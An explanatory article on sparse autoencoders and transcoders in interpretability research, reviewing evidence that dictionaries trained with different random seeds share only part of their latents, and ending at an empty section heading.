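# Do sparse autoencoders find a model's own features? Random seeds, skip transcoders and the evidence since 2025

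## Background: sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic text or adverbs of frequency. A transcoder has the same form but is trained to predict a layer's output from its input. Both tools belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts. Researchers have extracted millions of readable directions this way, but they disagree about whether the model itself computes with them.

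### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each stage of processing, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. The two main kinds of component are attention, which mostly moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time.

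An MLP layer multiplies its input vector h by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The b terms are constant offsets. In the original transformer, σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry of the long middle vector is a neuron. Each neuron has a row of W₁, which determines what kind of input activates it, and a column of W₂, which determines what it adds to the output when active.

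Some neurons stand for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of curve detectors in the early layers of an image classifier, but adds that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Most neurons in those models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as the colour red or a mention of a particular person) than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore give every feature its own direction, with some overlap between them. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others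 look slightly active too. If features are rare, two overlapping ones are seldom active together, and the nonlinear function can remove the small false signals. Each neuron then lies partly along many feature directions, so it responds to many features.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented additional ones by placing features at closer angles. A purely linear network never did this. In another experiment, they trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of 100 inputs, which takes two neurons per input if inputs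 don't share neurons. When the inputs were rare enough, these networks also represented more features than they had neurons, so a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

These were toy networks whose features the experimenters had chosen. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues list reasons for caution. Lecomte and colleagues found in 2024 that neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough neurons to give each feature its own, so polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Methods like SAEs can also find readable features where there is no superposition, so a readable dictionary is weak evidence for the hypothesis that motivated it.

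### The sparse autoencoder

If activation vectors really are sums of a few feature directions, the task is to recover the list of directions from a large sample of vectors. Signal-processing researchers and neuroscientists worked on this problem, sparse coding or dictionary learning, long before language models. An SAE tackles it with a network that has one hidden layer. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, write theirs as

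x̂ = D · TopK(Ex + e) + d

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ the reconstruction. The encoder matrix E has one row for each entry in the list. Multiplying x by a row, and adding that entry's offset from e, gives a number for how strongly x points in that row's direction. TopK keeps the k largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix D has one column per entry, and x̂ is the sum of the columns for the kept entries, each scaled by its number, plus a constant vector d. Training adjusts E, e, D and d to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small, without any labels for what the entries should stand for. The main experiments train on 8 billion tokens of text.

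A latent is an encoder row together with its decoder column, and the full set of latents is the dictionary. Many papers call the latent itself a "feature". Paulo and Belrose keep that word for the concept a latent may stand for, which is better because it leaves open whether the latent stands for anything. Their dictionaries range from about 32,000 latents for a small model to 131,000 for Llama 3 8B, with only dozens active on any one token.

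Something has to enforce that sparsity. An SAE with more latents than dimensions could otherwise use all of them at once and copy x almost perfectly while explaining nothing. The older method puts ReLU where TopK stands in the equation and adds a penalty to the training loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The vector z holds the latent activations, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their sizes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so they penalize the total size instead. This has a known side effect called shrinkage. Because the penalty grows with the size of each activation, training pushes activations down even when a feature is plainly present. The SAE could also lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by making all its activations tiny and its decoder columns long. Researchers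 prevent this by fixing each decoder column at length one.

TopK needs no penalty and causes no shrinkage of this kind, but it gives every token the same number of active latents, however simple or complicated the token is. A variant called BatchTopK sets the total for a batch of tokens instead, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. JumpReLU tends to reconstruct well, but according to Barez and colleagues it takes the most tuning, because a sparsity coefficient and the starting thresholds both need setting.

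Suppose four latents have raw values of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 on some token. ReLU leaves the first three active, TopK with k = 2 leaves the first two, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.5 leaves only the first. This example is simplified, because in practice training would adapt the weights to each rule. But the researcher chooses the rule and the value of k, and nothing in the language model determines either choice.

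Papers on this topic often use two measures of accuracy. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Cross-entropy loss increase, a more demanding measure, is how much worse the model predicts the next token when researchers replace x with x̂ inside the running model.

### The transcoder

An SAE trained on an MLP's output describes what came out and leaves aside how the MLP produced it. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, count this as a weakness of SAEs: they compress activations and do not model what the component does. The transcoder is the obvious repair. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave it its first thorough test, in this form:

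z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The equations are those of a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, except that x is now the MLP's input and the target is the MLP's output. That one change gives a latent a different meaning. In an SAE the encoder and decoder vectors of a latent belong to the same space, and both describe the same activation. In a transcoder the encoder vector belongs to the layer's input and the decoder vector to its output, so a latent amounts to a rule: when the input looks like this, add that to the output. A neuron has exactly this shape. The transcoder is itself an MLP, wider than the original and with far fewer units active at a time. (Paulo and colleagues later replaced the L1 penalty with TopK and added a linear connection straight from input to output, which makes a skip transcoder.)

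Transcoders are also harder to train, in principle. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that an SAE receives its target as input and only needs to find a sparse code for it. A transcoder never receives its target as input, so it has to learn which properties of the input determine the active latents and, at the same time, what those latents should write.

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to use transcoders to trace circuits, the chains of internal steps behind a particular behaviour. SAE latents are poorly suited to this because each one typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so an early latent's influence on a later one changes from text to text. For transcoders on different layers, the direct influence of an earlier latent on a later one (the part that doesn't run through attention) is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector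 with the later latent's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. This let the researchers guess at a latent's meaning without looking at any text. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the vocabulary items with the strongest direct effect were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "chenko", the endings of mainly Polish surnames.

To check that transcoder latents were as easy to interpret as SAE latents, they mixed 50 of each from the same layer of Pythia 410M, a small open model, and judged each one without knowing which kind it was. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents, which is roughly a tie, though the sample was small and relied on human judgment.

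### How a language model explains a latent and grades the explanation

Researchers use a language model to interpret latents because nobody can read through 131,000 of them by hand. The usual procedure comes from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the dictionary over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they then show 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens highlighted, to the language model Llama 3.1 70B and ask it for a brief explanation. One latent was active on passages about being forced to retreat, circling back and going back to something. The model explained this latent as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues put the cost at $200 for a million latents.

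Explanations based only on the passages with the strongest activations are specific but miss the weaker cases, while explanations based on a sample from the whole range are sometimes too vague to be useful.

A language model then grades the explanation by trying to use it. For the detection score, it reads the explanation and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in each of a set of passages. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose used 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't, so guessing gives 50%. For the fuzzing score, certain tokens in each passage are marked, and the grader judges whether they are the tokens where the latent is active. An explanation that names the right words but misses the context they need can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Both scores replaced simulation, an older and more compute-intensive method in which the grader predicts how strongly the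 latent activates at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.

These scores all measure how well a description in words predicts when a latent is active, but not what the latent does. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words related to reputation when activated. No simple description of the input fitted this latent, and its detection score was only 0.6. They proposed an additional score for such cases, based on intervening in the model. A latent could just as well have a clear explanation and a high score but little downstream effect. Detection and fuzzing are therefore reasonable tests of how easily a latent can be described, but poor tests of whether it contributes to the model's computation.

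### The hope of a complete list

Much of the early enthusiasm for SAEs came from the hope of finding every feature in a model, rather than just reading individual latents. Elhage and colleagues wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features" so that researchers could make statements about everything a model does, including behaviour that no test had triggered. They expected even a safe model to have a feature for deception, since a model that represents the world has to represent deceit. The more realistic claim would be that no such feature takes part in certain circuits. One route they proposed was to train a model as usual and then find its feature directions by dictionary learning, which is what SAEs attempt. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, tied the same idea to claims such as "a model will never lie", and called it vague and highly speculative.

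In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, objected to the assumption behind a complete list of a network's features. Smith accepted that networks represent many things as directions, which plenty of evidence supports. A complete list also requires that networks represent everything this way, and that each direction has one meaning a person can understand in isolation. Smith called this combination the strong feature hypothesis, and thought that a good deal of research relied on it without anyone quite defending it.

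Some objections concern what a single direction means. A computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which the program needs but which corresponds to nothing in its input or output. If a network has such variables, listing the texts that activate them will explain little. Other objections concern the set of latents an SAE learns. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An SAE with more latents than it needs may learn nine, one for each combination, instead of the model's six directions. An SAE could even have one latent for every data point, so learning more latents is not necessarily better. Smith's most basic objection, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can have knowledge without storing it as an item anywhere. A chess program may move its knights correctly because of many small dispositions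 that add up to the rule, with no direction that represents it.

The counter and the chess program are thought experiments, so they show only that the strong hypothesis could fail. Smith also granted that SAEs might be useful even if it did. Smith was blunter in a later review of the post, writing that "is wrong" would have made a better title, that belief in SAE latents as the model's true variables had become much less common, and that SAEs are useful as tools for exploration.

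### Three meanings of "the model's own units"

Part of the trouble is that the phrase "the features a model really uses" covers claims that call for different evidence.

"A model's own features" can mean a unique list, one that every good method would find. Suppose each activation vector is a sparse combination of columns from some true dictionary, plus noise. That dictionary is identifiable if training recovers it, except for the order and scale of its columns. Paulo and Belrose observe that the hope of a complete list presupposes a unique decomposition of this kind. They tested this directly by retraining with a new random seed, which produced a substantially different dictionary. Retraining is better at refuting this claim than at establishing the others. For example, principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions of greatest variation in data, always gives the same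 answer on the same data, but that doesn't make its components parts of the network's computation.

It can also mean parts that causally affect the model's behaviour, which researchers test by intervening on the model. Barez and colleagues suggest asking whether the concept disappears from the model's responses when a researcher removes the latent, whether activating the latent alone produces the behaviour, and whether the effect is confined to that concept. Imitating the layer's output well is not enough. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a type of transcoder that writes to several layers, then added correction terms for each prompt under study so that the outputs matched exactly. They still warned that the replacement might reach those outputs by different mechanisms, so they perturbed latents and compared the effects with predictions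 from their circuits. Most effects agreed qualitatively, with some deviations. Passing such tests doesn't show that a set of features is unique, either. In the coloured-shapes model, adding a "red square" direction would push the model towards both red and square, so a latent from the nine-entry dictionary could have exactly the effect expected from its label even though the model has only six directions.

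A model's "own features" can also mean its neurons. Ameisen and colleagues call neurons the network's basic computational units, which makes sense in an MLP because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, distinguishing the neuron axes from other directions in the space. Neurons exist in the weights before anyone trains a dictionary, so they don't depend on its random seed or sparsity rule. However, many neurons are hard to interpret, and this definition applies only where there are neurons to compare with. In the residual stream, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation picks out particular axes, and rotating the whole space, with matching changes to the surrounding weights, leaves the computation the same.

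## EleutherAI's experiment with different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested whether SAEs find a unique list of features. They trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines an SAE's starting weights. In their main experiment, fewer than half of the latents in one SAE had a close counterpart in the other.

EleutherAI first described the experiment in a short blog post based on two or three SAEs. Paulo and Belrose followed it with a paper on 28 January 2025, which they revised the next day. A further revision appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The blog post contradicts the papers on one of the main results.

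### The design

The main experiment uses Pythia 160M, a small open model. Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of its sixth MLP. They used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's own training dataset. Every SAE received the same tokens in the same order, so any difference between two trained SAEs comes from their starting weights.

A change of seed is about the smallest difference two training runs can have, so it is more notable when their results disagree. Two research groups studying the same model would normally differ in much more, such as their training text, dictionary size or sparsity rule. To see how general the effect was, Paulo and Belrose also trained SAEs on GPT-2, SmolLM (another small open model) and Llama 3 8B.

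### Pairing up the latents

Latents have no natural order, so two dictionaries can't be compared index by index. Swapping encoder rows 5 and 900 of a trained SAE, along with the matching decoder columns, doesn't change the function it computes. Two training runs could therefore learn the same latents but store them in a different order.

The solution is to pair each latent in dictionary A with exactly one latent in dictionary B so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. If B is just A with its latents reordered, each latent is paired with its copy and every pair has a cosine similarity of 1. Trying every possible pairing is infeasible even for a few dozen latents. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing far faster, but its running time still grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI reported that matching two dictionaries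 of 131,000 latents took 8 hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory, and for that reason it did not match larger dictionaries.

A small example shows what the algorithm does. Suppose each dictionary has three latents, with these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Of the six possible pairings, the one with the highest total matches A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, which gives 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.40 = 2.05. It doesn't use the highest number in the table, the 0.90 between A1 and B1. Pairing those two would leave only B2 or B3 for A2, and the total would be at most 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1.60. If a match requires a cosine above 0.7, two of the three pairs in the best pairing pass.

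A simpler method matches each latent to its nearest neighbour, even if another latent already has that match. A1 and A2 then both match to B1, and nothing matches to B2. The average of these highest cosines is the mean maximum cosine similarity, which the forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* credits to work by Sharkey and colleagues in 2022. In the example it is (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.40) / 3, or about 0.72. Starting from B's latents instead, the highest values are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40, which average 0.70. Bussmann and Leask point out in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* that the measure isn't symmetric. The result can therefore depend on which dictionary comes first.

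Paulo and Belrose preferred one-to-one matching on principle, but found that in real dictionaries it pairs most latents with their nearest neighbours. The fraction of shared features was essentially the same with nearest-neighbour matching.

Matching latents by their encoder vectors needn't give the same pairs as matching them by their decoder vectors. Training starts with the decoder as a copy of the encoder (its transpose), but the two can drift apart. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran the matching twice. For the decoders, they looked for the permutation matrix P that maximizes

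tr(Pᵀ D₁ᵀ D₂)

where the columns of D₁ and D₂ are the two sets of decoder vectors, scaled to length one. The product D₁ᵀD₂ is the table of cosines, P selects one entry from each row and column, and the trace adds up the selected entries. They did the same for the encoders. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings give its latent the same partner and the cosine is above 0.7 in both. Any latent that fails this test is "unpaired".

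### Where to draw the line

The cut-off of 0.7 has some support in the data. The cosine similarities between matched latents form a high group and a low group, and the encoder and decoder matchings mostly agree in the high group and mostly disagree in the low one. EleutherAI chose 0.7 because it excludes more than 99% of the latents on which the two matchings disagree. Bussmann and Leask had used the same value to compare SAEs of different sizes, and called their choice somewhat arbitrary. They noted that it was close to the point where two vectors become more aligned than perpendicular, an angle of 45 degrees.

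Still, the result depends on the cut-off. Where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed, the average cosine similarity was 0.72, barely above the cut-off, so many of the pairs that both matchings selected probably fall below it. EleutherAI also tried a more lenient measure that dropped the cut-off and required only that the two matchings agree. By that measure, more than 30% of latents still differed between seeds in a dictionary of 131,000.

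Where the matchings disagreed, the average cosine was 0.33. This is low, but it is above the 0.15 or so that the best of 32,768 random directions would typically reach with a given vector in Pythia 160M's 768-dimensional activation space. The fair baseline is probably higher than 0.15, because real activations don't fill the space evenly. Even so, an unpaired latent may well have a weakly similar latent in the other dictionary.

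### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose found that two Pythia SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of their features under the strict rule. For Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, two SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one MLP shared 30%. Both the model and the dictionary were larger for Llama, so this comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary size.

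EleutherAI reported a Pythia figure of 53% in its blog post, for the same layer, dictionary size, amount of text and matching rule. Paulo and Belrose already reported 42% in their January 2025 paper, and they don't explain the change in either version of it. The average cosines are 0.72 and 0.33 in the blog post and both versions of the paper, which makes the change harder to explain. The later figure is the one to cite, but an 11-point gap for what looks like the same measurement is a good reason not to rely on the exact percentage.

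A latent with no counterpart in one other run might have one in a third. To find out, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, making nine in all, and matched all 36 pairs. They took each SAE in turn as the base and counted the latents that had no counterpart in any of the other eight. On average, about 35% of the base dictionary was still on its own. (In the blog post, the unmatched share had already fallen to 35% with a third SAE, from 47% with two.)

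The result for nine runs shows that latents differ greatly in how reproducible they are, which a single percentage for two runs can't show. If every latent had the same 42% chance of having a counterpart in each new run, independently of the other runs, only about 1% would still lack one after eight further runs (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). The actual figure is 35%, so some latents must turn up in run after run while others almost never do.

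Paulo and Belrose also fitted curves to the share of latents left unmatched as the number of runs, n, grew. A power law with an added constant, a·n⁻ᵇ + c, fitted significantly better than a pure power law, a·n⁻ᵇ, which falls towards zero. If the share does level off at c, some latents would never have a counterpart, however many SAEs researchers trained.

This is suggestive, but it rests on groups of two to nine runs, and over that range a very slow decline is hard to tell from a floor. Paulo and Belrose claim only that some latents have no counterpart when the number of SAEs is small. Later researchers have trained as many as 96 SAEs.

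### Latents without a counterpart

The evidence only partly supports one possible explanation, which is that unpaired latents are rarely active, hard to interpret and uninteresting.

Paulo and Belrose counted how often each latent was active over 10 million tokens. The most frequently active latents had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the least frequently active had none. But between these extremes, many latents with no counterparts were active more often than typical latents with counterparts in all eight, and frequency seemed to fall as the average cosine similarity between counterparts increased. Rarity therefore can't fully explain why some latents lack counterparts, and discarding rare latents wouldn't leave a reproducible dictionary.

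They also had Llama 3.1 70B explain all the latents from two of the SAEs and score each explanation on 100 passages where the latent was active and 100 where it wasn't. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of scores below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Features shared by more SAEs scored higher on average. Most latents with a low cosine had low or middling scores, but a substantial fraction of those that appeared in only one SAE scored well.

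The paper gives examples from two seeds, with detection scores in brackets:

| Cosine | Latent from seed 1 | Its match from seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.865) | Single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words, often not English (0.56) |
| 0.27 | Definite articles and other common words in formal and legal language (0.91) | Punctuation or short words that connect or separate clauses (0.46) |
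| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions, usually in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.75 | Percent symbols (0.95) | Percent symbols (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |

In the last two rows, the paired explanations describe the same thing, even at 0.75, just above the cut-off, which suggests that the matching method works. The first three rows show that one run can learn a latent with a clear meaning while another learns nothing close to it.

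Paulo and Belrose picked the unpaired examples for contrast, looking for a high score from seed 1 and a low score from seed 2, so the table shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. The SAE from seed 2 may still represent Supreme Court citations. It has no single latent pointing in nearly the same direction as the one from seed 1, but several of its latents together might cover the same passages. All three unpaired examples from seed 1 involve legal text, which would fit with the two SAEs dividing the same subject differently. A direct test would compare the passages on which whole groups of latents are active, which one-to-one matching can't do.

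Paulo and Belrose concluded that a single training run probably misses some interpretable features. If so, interpretability and reproducibility are partly separate, and a latent with a high detection score may not appear in a second SAE.

### Dictionary size, sparsity and training time

Paulo and Belrose then varied the training settings, mostly on Pythia 160M, to see what made two runs agree more or less.

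Larger dictionaries and those with a higher k agreed less. Longer training increased agreement, so some of the disagreement after 8 billion tokens may be due to unfinished training. Agreement varied little across the middle layers but was lower in the early layers and the last one. SAEs on the MLPs of GPT-2 and SmolLM agreed more than SAEs on the residual stream, though this wasn't true of Pythia.

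Agreement across seeds also depended on the sparsity rule. On GPT-2, the older ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than the newer TopK SAEs, even at a similar level of sparsity. Gated SAEs, which change the encoder to reduce shrinkage, also agreed more when they used an L1 penalty. EleutherAI had expected something like this in its blog post, suggesting that L1 training pushes less aggressively for sparsity, which it said was why researchers had moved away from the older SAEs.

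In these experiments, training larger dictionaries made two runs agree less. Paulo and Belrose wrote that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". This is perhaps the most awkward result for anyone hoping for a complete list of features, because a natural response to missing features is to train a larger dictionary.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* independently found the same trend in GPT-2 small. It compared SAEs trained on OpenWebText with two different seeds, using nearest-neighbour matching of decoder vectors. The matched share fell from 83% for 3,072 latents to 66% for 6,144 and 55% for 12,288, but the number of matched latents rose from roughly 2,600 to 4,000 and then 6,700. These counts are approximate because nearest-neighbour matching can count one latent several times, but they suggest that larger dictionaries find more reproducible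 latents along with a faster-growing number of unreproducible ones.

In a second set of runs, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, the share stayed at 71% for the two smaller sizes and fell to 56% for the largest. The same post also compared SAEs trained on different text collections. They matched on only 6% to 29% of their latents, which was lower than in any of its comparisons between seeds. This fits the idea that changing the seed is a mild test.

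### How Paulo and Belrose read the result

Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than an exhaustive, universal list of the features a model truly uses. They described the search for features as dividing that space into useful categories, which researchers can then divide further. They attributed the disagreement between seeds to a training loss with many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve, but added that one might have expected those solutions to have more in common.

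For TopK SAEs of these sizes, the experiment is strong evidence against a unique list of features, but weaker evidence about any individual latent. A 42% overlap is far more than chance would produce under such a strict rule, and a latent that reappears in all nine runs clearly reflects something in the activations beyond its starting weights. Since all nine SAEs learned from the same text, the latent could still reflect a regularity of that text rather than a unit of the model's computation.

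An unpaired latent is harder to interpret. It might be a real feature that other runs happened to miss, or one of many equally good ways to divide up some region of the space. In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose remarked that if each latent corresponds to a learned feature, close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed. Their ICLR version omits that remark, which is an improvement because the experiment measures only how often latents recur.

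### Earlier reports of stable dictionaries

The result was surprising partly because earlier work had found dictionaries to be quite stable. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared SAEs of the same size on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) also found that ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small learned similar features from different seeds.

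| Source | Where the SAE was trained | Sparsity rule | Latents | Matching | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP | TopK | 32,768 | One to one, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | TopK | 131,000 | One to one, encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream | ReLU with L1 penalty | 3,072 | Nearest neighbour, decoder only | 94% |
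| Braun and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream | ReLU with L1 penalty | 46,080 at the start, about 26,000 in use | Nearest neighbour, decoder only | High, with no percentage |

Paulo and Belrose attributed the contrast to the earlier SAEs having fewer latents and using ReLU instead of TopK. Both points hold for the SAEs of Leask and colleagues, which had less than a tenth as many latents. Size alone could account for a good part of the gap if agreement between seeds falls as ReLU SAEs get larger, as it does for TopK SAEs.

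Dictionary size is a less convincing explanation for Braun and colleagues' results. Their dictionary started with 46,080 entries, more than the 32,768 in the main Pythia experiment, and about 26,000 were still in use after training. The sparsity rule is a more plausible explanation, especially as Paulo and Belrose saw the same contrast between L1 and TopK in their own GPT-2 runs.

Training length can't explain why Leask and colleagues found higher agreement. Longer training makes runs agree more, but they trained on only 300 million tokens, against 8 billion for the Pythia SAEs. The matching rule may explain part of the gap. Requiring the encoders to agree as well as the decoders can only lower the score, and *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* found noticeably more matches by decoder than by encoder. But the model and the part of it under study also differ between the experiments,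 so no one factor accounts for the whole gap between 94% and 42%.

There were already some signs that TopK SAEs trained with different seeds don't align well on their own. Paulo and Belrose cite 2024 work by Luke Marks and colleagues, who improved TopK SAEs by training two with different seeds and forcing them to align. This would hardly have helped if the two had already aligned without it.

Leask and colleagues argued that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be broken into smaller parts. They found that dictionaries of different sizes fail this standard. So a dictionary can reproduce well across seeds at one size and still depend on the researcher's choice of size.

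Braun and colleagues had meanwhile found a kind of SAE that was unstable even though it did not use TopK. Their end-to-end SAE learns to preserve the model's final predictions rather than to reconstruct activations. They replace the real activations with the SAE's output, run the rest of the model, and penalize any change in the predicted probabilities. This directly favours latents that matter to the model's behaviour. The end-to-end SAE also needed fewer active latents per token than an ordinary SAE, about 28 rather than about 69, for nearly the same increase in cross-entropy loss.

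But its latents were quite different from one seed to the next. Braun and colleagues took this to mean that many different sets of features can produce the same predictions through different paths in the later layers. When they added a penalty for changing the activations in those layers, the latents became similar across seeds again.

Of the SAEs that Braun and colleagues tested, the purely end-to-end one was trained most strongly to find latents that affect the model's predictions. It was also the least reproducible, so latents can be effective without being unique.

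### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models and for selected layers of a third, because few researchers outside industry could afford to train a full set. While Paulo and Belrose were preparing their paper, Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that it had used the same random seed for every SAE in the collection.

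This affects research that compares SAEs from different layers. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched latents between layers of Gemma 2 to follow features as they develop through the model, and reported good results. Their method uses only the SAEs' weights. With a shared seed, SAEs of the same shape can start from the same weights, so a latent on one layer and the latent in the same position on the next may initially point in the same direction. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, since each layer only adds to the residual stream, so training may push both latents the same way. The two latents could then end up similar partly because of their shared starting weights.

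Paulo and Belrose think the positive results across layers probably depend on the shared seed. That is plausible, given how much the seed mattered in their own experiments, but they didn't measure how large the effect is on Gemma 2. Neighbouring layers would likely still agree to some extent if their SAEs were trained with different seeds, because the layers carry much of the same information. Measuring how much would require retraining the SAEs for at least one layer in each pair with a new seed, then matching them again.

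## Which features return when training is repeated

Paulo and Belrose's nine runs implied that some latents return in almost every run and others in almost none. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs to measure how often each latent returns. About half of the latents returned nearly every time, and about a tenth almost never did. The latents that return matter more to the model's predictions on average, and they respond to different kinds of text than those that rarely return.

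### Measuring how often a feature returns

The main experiment uses TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64, trained on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7. Each SAE received a billion tokens of web text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Gerasimov and colleagues took one SAE as an anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. A latent has a match in another SAE if any decoder vector there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They estimate its reappearance probability as

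p̂ = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

They call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95, which means it has a match in at least 91 of the 95 other SAEs, and unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05, which means a match in at most 4. Estimating p̂ accurately takes many runs. For a latent that returns half the time, the typical error is about 5 percentage points with 95 comparisons, but 18 points with the eight comparisons available from nine SAEs.

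About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable, and the mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. The other 38% belong to neither group by Gerasimov and colleagues' own cut-offs, although their paper describes two separate groups with relatively few features between them. These intermediate features must average about 0.6 for the overall mean to be 0.75, and over a thousand of them fall just short of the stable cut-off.

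The sizes of the groups depend on the cut-offs. Raising the required cosine similarity shrinks the stable group and enlarges the unstable one for every kind of SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues tried. They also report 45% stable and 8% unstable for what appears to be the same model, layer and dictionary size, without explaining the difference. The evidence therefore supports only rough figures of about half stable and about a tenth unstable.

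Stable and unstable features also appeared in other layers and models. In dictionaries with 16,384 latents, the unstable share was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2, 3% at layer 10, and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. The highest share was 47%, in a Pythia 160M dictionary with 65,536 latents. In GPT-2, stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer's SAE.

### Why 52% is not an improvement on 42%

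The closest GPT-2 equivalent to the 42% of features that Paulo and Belrose found two Pythia SAEs to share is the mean reappearance probability, which is 75%. This is the average chance that a latent has a match in another SAE, so it is also the share of latents expected to match in any one SAE. The 52% figure for stable features uses a stricter test, because a stable feature has to return in nearly all of 95 runs, while a shared one has to return in only one.

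Even 75% and 42% aren't comparable, because Paulo and Belrose's strict rule covers both encoders and decoders, while Gerasimov and colleagues looked only at decoders, which can only raise the figure. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the decoder-only measure as "fraction paired" and the stricter one as "shared features".

The experiments also studied different models and different parts of them, and Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries were twice as large, which tends to reduce agreement. The difference in matching rules hardly matters. Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents match the same partner, but when they switched to one-to-one matching, the set of matched features stayed about 98% the same.

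### Removing features from the reconstruction

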